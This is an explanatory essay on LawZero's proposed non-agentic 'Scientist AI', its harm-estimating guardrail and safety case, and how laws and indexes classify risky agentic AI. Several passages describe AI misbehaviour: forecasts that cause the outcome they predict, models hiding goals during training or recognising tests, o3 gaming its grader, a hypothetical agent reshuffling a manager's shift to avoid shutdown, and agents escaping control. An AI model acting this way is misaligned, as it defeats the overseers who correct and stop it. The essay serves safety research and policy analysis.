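Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its weight, so a complicated theory has to predict the data better to end up with as much weight as a simple one. The inference machine answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate this average, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

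Bengio and colleagues hope that learning how the world works will take much less data than learning to answer every question about it directly. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large neural network. DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed humans by practising on games generated from the rules. They acknowledge that this approach has generally done worse than other approaches when a system has to learn the rules for itself, and that nobody has tried the training methods at the scale of the leading models.

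Scientist AI would also learn from text differently. If someone writes that a bridge is safe, an ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a process called contextualisation, which records only that the person made the claim and leaves the system to estimate whether the bridge is safe. The system receives measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs as facts. It is meant to explain why people write as they do, including when they lie or pursue goals, without learning to behave like them.

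### Blocking an agent's actions

One proposed use for Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. It estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent wants to delete a company's old backups, and the company blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. One theory is that nothing uses the backups, which would put the chance of harm at 1 per cent. Another is that nothing uses them except the billing system, which reads them every December. That would put the chance of harm at 40 per cent. The second theory takes three more bits to state, so it starts with an eighth of the first theory's weight.

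The guardrail then receives evidence of a burst of disk activity last December, which is four times as likely if the billing system uses the backups. Later it receives access logs that show no reads of the backups, a result ten times as likely if nothing uses them.

| Evidence so far | Weight of "unused" | Weight of "billing uses them" | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
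| None | 89% | 11% | 5.3% | Block |
| Burst of disk activity | 67% | 33% | 14% | Block |
| Burst, but no reads in the logs | 95% | 5% | 2.9% | Allow |

A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated 1 per cent every time and allowed the deletion immediately. Averaging makes the guardrail more cautious when a less likely theory predicts something much worse. When a safety rule is ambiguous, the same method can block an action even if only one plausible reading of the rule forbids it.

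The neural network only approximates these averages, so Bengio and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when its estimate is uncertain. They also say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Otherwise the AI might find a harmful plan whose consequences the guardrail couldn't foresee. In the short term, they would build guardrails by training existing language models further, which is quicker but offers weaker assurances.

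A newer version of the guardrail also checks the predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. The guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the rule in terms of odds. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer:

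increase in risk = log(odds of harm if released) − log(odds of harm if withheld)

If the chance of harm in the toxin example were 1 per cent without the answer, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. A guardrail that blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds would block this one. But it would allow an answer that raised the chance of harm from 50 to 60 per cent, because that multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Designers would probably also need to limit the absolute increase in the chance of harm.

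Someone could also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. If 20 answers each multiply the odds by 1.5, together they raise the odds about 3,300-fold, which turns a risk of 1 in 100,000 into about 3 per cent. The 2026 paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that all the answers share one risk budget. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which won't always be true. For example, a guardrail that stops a self-driving car from turning still has to leave it with something safe to do.

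### How a predictor could come to steer

A system trained only to predict could still learn to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil who has to predict how the team will do at the World Cup. The player could make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly.

An AI could do something similar just by publishing forecasts. Suppose a trusted system announces the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 10 per cent, few customers react and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If it announces 98 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.98. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second scores better under a common rule that squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9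 = 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the second.

If developers score the system after its forecasts have influenced events, training will favour an alarming forecast that ruins a bank, even if the system has no aim of harming banks. The scoring rule rewards confident forecasts that come true, and an alarming forecast can cause the failure it predicts.

The main remedy is to keep training from ever depending on the consequences of the system's answers. In the 2025 design, the system learns from a fixed set of data and has no contact with the outside world during training. The 2026 paper calls this requirement consequence-invariance and extends it to less obvious kinds of feedback. For example, developers must not choose which version to keep based on how well its published forecasts turned out. They may add later events to the data for a future version, but only as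 ordinary observations.

This rule could be hard to follow in a competitive market, because people normally judge forecasters by their track record. If customers move to the company whose forecasts have been most accurate, the market could select for systems that influence events, even if every developer trains its system on fixed data.

Without feedback from events, training no longer favours the 98 per cent forecast, but both forecasts are still accurate, so something has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the surrounding software, which would follow a written rule, such as choosing the forecast that leads to less harm. The system as a whole would still affect what happens to the bank, but people could inspect the rule behind its choice.

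Another remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In this case, the answer is 10 per cent. This removes the system's influence from the question, but it can make the answer less useful. For example, a traffic forecast that doesn't account for how drivers respond to it might send them all down the same side street.

Bengio and colleagues consider other ways agency could emerge. A system that remembered earlier conversations might develop lasting goals, so Scientist AI would start afresh with each question. A question that assumes something impossible has no correct answer, which would leave room for a hidden goal to influence the output, so the guardrail would refuse it. The world model might also adopt a theory that contains a hidden agenda. They think this is unlikely because an agenda that took only ten extra bits to describe would make the theory 1,024 times less probable,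 and working on a secret plan would use computation that the system needs for prediction. But they say this threat needs more research.

### The safety case

The 2026 paper tries to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place. Since the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in many connected cases. The main theorem is

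chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with about the same overall error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If one in a billion predictors were dangerous and training made them at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

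The result depends on whether R and C are small. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing in training favours dangerous answers. The argument for a small R is that a major harm would require many errors that fit together. In the paper's hypothetical example, a guardrail for a mental health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

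The paper notes that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent, and real errors probably wouldn't be. A predictor that had learned to underestimate the danger of friendly conversations might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1 per cent of predictors had that flaw, R could be close to 1 per cent. Nobody can currently calculate R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors, which could prove that R is too large but not that it is small enough.

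They also acknowledge that a network might represent something internally that it can't express in its answers, a problem that their method only partly solves. The safety case doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or agents built on top of the predictor.

### What LawZero has produced

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). It has since received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

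LawZero's main publication so far is the safety case, released in July 2026. The paper specifies what contextualisation has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and several of its assumptions about how well the predictor will learn are left for later experiments. LawZero has also run experiments on existing models. One study, listed on its *Research* page, found that open models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use similar disturbances during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. A model with hidden goals could then behave well only during training.

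The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero is also developing products to sell. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), research director Iulian Serban calls Scientist AI the ideal way to monitor the leading AI systems and block their harmful actions. A business selling such monitoring would depend on other companies continuing to sell agents.

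### The economic case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen answered Karnofsky in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would be worth more than tools because a tool has to wait for a person to approve its advice. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and calculations will learn faster than one that takes whatever it is given. Even a developer who wanted a tool would therefore have reasons to make it more like an agent.

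Kokotajlo (2022), in *Why agents are powerful*, adds that an agent can use its knowledge, money and influence to gain more of all three, which helps with almost any difficult goal. He expects developers who select only for power and generality to end up with agents, because making an equally powerful system without agency takes "something clever and costly".

Kokotajlo argues that people with good AI tools may not keep up with AI agents, because the agents can use the same tools. He compares the person to a passenger in a car. A rider's strength and balance help steer a dirt bike, but a passenger in a more powerful vehicle only adds weight during the trip. He describes his theory as an early version based on analogies and intuitions, without a proof or a decisive experiment.

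How much time human approval adds depends on how often the system has to stop for it. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each takes an AI one minute, and a person needs ten minutes to approve each one. The job takes 100 minutes without approval and more than 18 hours with it. If a guardrail could safely approve 95 steps and send only five to a person, the job would take two and a half hours, ignoring the guardrail's own time. That might be fast enough for many buyers, but they would then be running an agent with a guardrail, and the system as a whole would still have agency.

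Until recently, the biggest practical objection to Bengio's proposal was that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn’t one", according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Bengio now believes that developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The agent's goals would be written in code that people can read, and the predictor would check its actions. The July safety case doesn't cover such an agent, and LawZero says it is still researching the idea.

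### Putting the answers to work

A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent without LawZero's help. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a scaffold would be enough, as it is in Veedrac's paperclip story.

They propose using the guardrail, along with good security and laws, to prevent this. The guardrail could block a step that would make the system harder to shut down, since the 2026 paper lists escape from human oversight among the harms the guardrail could be set to prevent. But anyone who stole the predictor could remove the guardrail, and a company in a hurry might raise the threshold until the guardrail blocked almost nothing.

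Even so, an agent built this way should be easier to control than one with a goal hidden in its network, because the predictor would have no goal of its own to protect. The design is meant to keep the goals where people can edit them, whereas corrigibility research looks for ways to make a system with goals accept correction. The design won't help much if the agent's owner is causing the harm.

### Whether research needs an agent

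Scientists do more than answer questions. They choose experiments, notice surprises and keep working on a problem for years, so a system without goals might be a poor researcher.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help choose experiments by estimating how much information each would provide. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment will give a positive result with probability 0.9 if the first theory is true and 0.1 if the second is true. For another experiment, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. On average, the first experiment provides about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, and the second provides about 0.03. The system would propose experiments like the first, a guardrail would check that they were safe, and people would carry them out.

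The software is still selecting for an outcome, because it favours experiments for the information they will yield. A system that pursued information without limits might tamper with an experiment or its equipment. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger and would exclude such actions from the experiments the system can consider. Their design therefore keeps some goal-directed search but restricts what it can affect, much as Stockfish searches only over chess moves.

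This approach works well for proofs and calculations, because a system can search through them entirely on a computer. It is less suited to research that involves running a laboratory, buying materials and persuading colleagues. The 2026 paper proposes letting software search databases and run programs for the predictor, but only to improve its answer to the current question. The paper leaves the design of a full research agent for later. If the hardest research depends on adjusting a plan thousands of times as results arrive, people will have to do much of that work or hand it to an agent.

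### What present products show

The leading AI companies already sell agents that write code and use computers, and OpenAI gives its own agents research tasks that would take a person hours. The companies wouldn't invest so much in agents unless they expected people to pay for them, so the demand is probably real. But buyers of a coding agent want working software, and sales don't show whether they care if the agent has its own goals.

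Some AI systems are very useful in a narrow field without being agents. Bengio and colleagues cite protein structure prediction, where AI has greatly advanced biology by answering one kind of question well. But a company choosing a general assistant will compare Scientist AI with agents that can do the whole job.

Timing may matter as much as demand. Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Such a pause would give LawZero time to catch up, but LawZero can't count on it happening.

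Much therefore depends on whether Kokotajlo is right that a powerful system without agency has to be costly. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2026 that Scientist AI could keep the predictive ability of an ordinary language model with the same kind of network, data and computation, but they haven't yet tested this. A direct test would be to train both kinds of system on the same budget and compare how well they answer hard questions.

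## Which systems count as risky on this view

If agency is the main source of danger in powerful AI, people who buy, insure or regulate AI need a way to tell which systems have the dangerous kind. They can turn the claim into four questions about any system:

- Does training or search select its outputs for the outcomes they lead to?
- If something blocks the usual route to an outcome, does that selection find another?
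- Do its outputs and its model of the world reach the people who could stop it?
- Is it capable enough for the rest to matter?

Reaching the people in charge takes both knowledge of them and some means of affecting them or their off switch.

| System | Selects for outcomes | Finds new routes | Reaches the people in charge | Capable enough | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, on the board | No | Only at chess | It has an answer to any move, but it can neither represent nor affect someone who closes the program. |
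| Protein-structure predictor | No | No | No | Only in biology | Its training rewards accurate structures, and it does nothing if people ignore or misuse its answers. |
| Recommender system | Yes | Partly, when engineers retrain it | Partly | Partly | It influences millions of users, perhaps including its own engineers, but doesn't represent them as people who could switch it off. |
| Chat model without tools | Partly | Partly, within a conversation | Partly | Yes | It knows a lot about people and off switches, but it can affect the world only through what its user reads. |
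| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Depends on its permissions | Increasingly | It tries other commands when one fails, and some of them may affect the software that supervises it. |
| Long-running team of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has network access | Yes | When one agent stops, another can continue from the messages and files it left behind. |

A system that gets four yeses needs a further test, in which the operator withdraws permission halfway through a task and sees how the system responds. The four answers don't show that it would resist its operator, because a corrigible agent would get them too. Such an agent could know about the off switch and be able to disable it, but still leave it alone.

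The recommender is the hardest to classify. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, point out that even a simple predictive algorithm may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how developers train it. If a company bans one kind of inflammatory video, the next round of training may lead the recommender to promote another kind that holds attention just as well. The recommender persists in this way only because engineers regularly retrain it. It can therefore do a lot of damage, but nobody needs to worry that it will resist being turned off.

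### One model, several verdicts

The chat model, the coding agent and the team in the table could all run on the same neural network. A hospital, for example, could give one model three jobs. In the first, it helps staff write letters in a chat window. In the second, it has read access to the staff rota and warns managers about unfilled shifts. In the third, it can edit the rota and send email, and a scaffold prompts it every few minutes to keep all shifts filled.

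Suppose a manager decides to switch the system off on Friday and puts this in the calendar. The chat version cannot find out. The version that reads the rota might see the entry, but it can only write a warning. The third version could move the manager to a night shift on Friday, though whether it would depends on its training and instructions. All three versions have the same model weights, but only the third can change the manager's shift.

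Evidence from real systems supports this. OpenAI's models behaved much better on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt than without them, so a verdict on the model alone would have been badly wrong for one of the two settings.

The model still matters, because a scaffold can't supply abilities that the model lacks, and habits learned in training persist in every product that uses the model. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Testing each family in a few typical scaffolds would cover much of the market. But a developer can't foresee every scaffold that customers will build, so a model that passes its tests at release may still be risky in a later product.

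### Published criteria

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes dangerous systems by three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model fairly accurately represents what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings.

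His practical test for strategic awareness is whether a system can answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. It also has to use this knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo plans but models only the Go board, so it fails. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request also fails if it isn't choosing its words to advance an objective of its own.

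Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. The leading agents now have both, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Carlsmith worries about these systems in particular because they could work against attempts to contain them. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist cleanup. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised this to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

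Chan and colleagues don't draw a line between agents and other systems. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can reach a goal without being told how
- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if designed for a particular measurable objective
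- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time.

In their example of a literature review, a search engine leaves the user to choose queries, read papers and write the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They count a factory robot as autonomous but not agentic, because it affects only the product it is making.

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used these characteristics in *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of 67 agents available in 2024. They listed complete systems rather than bare language models, and excluded any system without meaningfully more agency than the version of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o.

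For the next edition, Staufer and colleagues changed the criteria to autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, and gave some of them working thresholds. For example, an agent must reliably make at least three tool calls without help, choose its own tools and be able to change things on a computer. These thresholds are low by the standards of 2026, and none of the criteria measures what happens after a setback.

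Boddy and Joseph's dimensions of preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence fill that gap. Set against the four questions, each list covers something that another leaves out:

| Question | Carlsmith | Chan and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues | Boddy and Joseph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects for outcomes | Agentic planning | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Preference rigidity, in part |
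| Finds new routes | Implied by planning | Underspecification, in part | Generality, in part | Goal persistence |
| Reaches the people in charge | Strategic awareness | Directness of impact | Autonomy, environmental interaction | Independent operation, in part |
| Capable enough | Advanced capability | Not included | Not included | Deliberately excluded |

The most important difference is in the row about people. Carlsmith asks what a system knows about power and says explicitly that it needs no particular opportunities to act, so a system that only answers questions can qualify. Chan and colleagues ask what a system can affect and don't mention what it knows about its operators. An operator needs to ask both what a system knows about power and what it can affect.

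Public documents rarely contain enough information to answer these questions. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of their 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

### Dials for agency

Boddy and Joseph want regulators to measure and limit agency directly, inside the network. They think it would be harder for a deceptive model to fool this kind of test than one based only on its behaviour.

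Their method starts by recording a model's internal activity in many multi-step situations, some showing a lot of persistence, say, and others very little. A simple classifier, called a reader probe, learns to score the activity for persistence. A second probe supplies a direction in which to push it. While the model runs, software changes the activity *h* at chosen layers of the network to

h + α · v

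where *v* is the direction and α is the strength of the push. A push with α = 1 moves the reader probe's score by one standard deviation. The operator sets a dial between −1 and 1. If the dial is at −0.5 and the probe reads 0.3, the software keeps adjusting α until the reading comes down to −0.5. Independence and preference rigidity would each have a dial of their own.

With such a measure, regulators could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars. They could set different limits for different industries and forbid any system above a certain level. Insurers could put pressure on developers by charging more for systems with high readings, as they once pushed carmakers towards airbags.

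All of this depends on a technique that nobody has yet shown to work for agency. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the technique needs testing, and the similar adjustments that Arghal and colleagues tried had no reliable effect. Models can often detect such adjustments, so a model might also learn to behave differently while someone is adjusting it.

Even a perfect measure of a model's persistence would not cover the whole system, because a scaffold can supply persistence that the model lacks. Turning down a single setting for persistence would also make the system give up more easily after both a crash and an order to stop, but a customer wants it to give up only after the order.

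Boddy and Joseph also go too far in calling agency a risk "at any level". A chess engine has plenty of agency, but regulators should not spend time on one.

### What triggers the rules

Lawmakers have mostly started with a model's size when deciding which systems are risky. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can comply with part of the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the code's strictest obligations, which apply to models with systemic risk.

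The independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider other thresholds, including some based on capability.

Agency enters at the next stage, when a company has to work out what its model might do. The code requires it to assess four risks in every case, one of which is loss of control, meaning that humans lose the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The code then lists possible sources of risk under three headings:

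- capabilities, such as long-range planning, using tools and evading human oversight
- propensities, such as resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems
- affordances and circumstances, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight.

These lists cover all four questions. The code applies to providers of models, not of finished systems, but it sensibly requires them to test a model with tools and scaffolding equivalent to those they expect it to be used with.

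California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The model must also have broad training data and be adaptable to many tasks, so no chess engine or protein predictor would qualify, however much computing went into it. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

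SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Only the second and third of these require the model to be something like an agent.

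Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Loss of control counts if it injures or kills someone. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that openly ignored an order to stop, without lying or hurting anyone, might therefore never appear in a report. If agency is the danger, this is a serious gap, because such resistance would warn the operator before anyone was hurt.

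New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws, too, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Bills in Congress

Several proposals were before Congress in late 2026, but none had become law by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It comes closer than any other bill to the view that persistence against the operator is what matters, but whether it covers a system depends on training cost and revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), to be covered, a system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator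 at least $500 million in the previous year.

The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have applied to that breach. It covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach mostly involved an unreleased model and began in a test. SB 53 is better on this point because it requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

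The FRONTIER Act would require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that these requirements would vary with the developer's size. But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says they would depend on what a system can do, and would be lightest for companies that only use other firms' tools. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier draft applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue.

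The American AI Security Act is a purer example of a capability test. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the National Security Agency would examine models before release for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Those reviews would find a dangerous assistant, but they might easily pass a model that resists being stopped, unless it was also good at hacking.

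Three members of the House published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That wording could cover both an out-of-control agent and a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas.

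Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take.

### What companies decide for themselves

SB 53 and the EU code leave much of the detail to the companies, and neither sets a level of agency that a company must not exceed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU code calls for a framework with tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier needs, and an estimate of when the company will reach the next tier.

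"Loss of control" appears in the laws and in several companies' safety policies, but Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* says that decision-makers lack a shared, usable understanding of the phrase. Two companies could both truthfully say they guard against loss of control, even if one applies the phrase to an agent that copies itself to another server and the other only to an agent that nobody can switch off.

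Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge. The bill treats escape as a danger in its own right, but sets the bar for intervening so high that an agent that had escaped once and done little damage might not meet it.

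### Errors of a test based on agency

A regulator who looked only for agency would miss some very dangerous systems, such as a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen more contagious or an unreliable classifier connected to nuclear missiles. SB 53 and the American AI Security Act would both handle the chatbot better, because they count help with weapons as a risk whether or not the system providing it is an agent.

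If agency were the only test, less dramatic harms would go unnoticed too. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, from bias and lost privacy to large-scale terrorism, and judge each effort on its merits. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on agency alone, but it doesn't show that agency is a poor guide to the danger of losing control of AI.

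The opposite error is to flag systems that are persistent and harmless. Plenty of ordinary software is built to keep trying, and most of it should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator examines 10,000 AI products, of which 20 are dangerous in the way the claim describes. Its test of agency catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

| Products tested | Dangerous ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Share of flagged products that are dangerous |
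|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Only the 200 most capable | 18 | 9 | 67% |

The second row assumes that all 20 dangerous products are among the 200 most capable. If so, a quick check of capability removes nearly all the false alarms and misses none of the dangerous products. This is the best reason for the laws to start with size. Computing power is a crude measure of capability, but a company knows it before training begins and can't dispute it. The drawback is that nobody looks at the products below the threshold. Training computation also doesn't measure how many copies of a model will run, or for how long, so the 1,200 agents on the Hugging Face attackers' message board added nothing to the total used for a legal threshold.

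Systems may also behave differently when tested. A model that recognises a shutdown test could comply because the test evidently rewards compliance, much as o3 adjusted to what it believed its grader rewarded. The EU code lists a model's ability to know when it is being evaluated as a source of risk and directs companies to minimise deception during tests.

Even if a test is honest, an agent that obeyed every order to stop in 1,000 trials could still refuse up to 3,000 of the million such orders that a company might give it in a year. This estimate holds only if the trials resemble real use, and they would not if the agent recognised that it was being tested.

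Incidents outside tests are therefore valuable evidence, and the laws rightly require reports of them. It also makes sense to exclude behaviour that a test was meant to provoke, because companies would otherwise have a reason not to look for it. But the AI Kill Switch Act would exclude even an attack on another company that no test was meant to provoke.

### Errors of a capability test

A capability test measures what a system can do when it tries. Two coding agents might get the same score even though one stops when its operator withdraws permission and the other looks for a way around the restriction. On the view that agency is the danger, this is the most important difference between them, and the score doesn't reflect it.

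The score is also easy to underestimate. A model may do badly on purpose, or do much better a month later in a new scaffold. Examiners who test one agent at a time won't learn what hundreds can do together. The EU code requires companies to adapt the scaffolding and tools to bring out a model's full ability, which helps with systems they can foresee.

It is also unclear how capable a system must be to count as risky. Carlsmith knew of no good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists. The power a skill gives changes as the world does. For example, being able to find flaws in software gives less power once defenders have the same tools, and more once hospitals and power stations depend on the software.

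Regulating by capability tests can also penalise a design that is less risky on this view. If Scientist AI worked as Bengio hopes, it would score about as well as the best agents on questions about viruses and computer networks. A law based only on those scores would put the same burden on both, so developers would have no legal reason to choose the one without goals.
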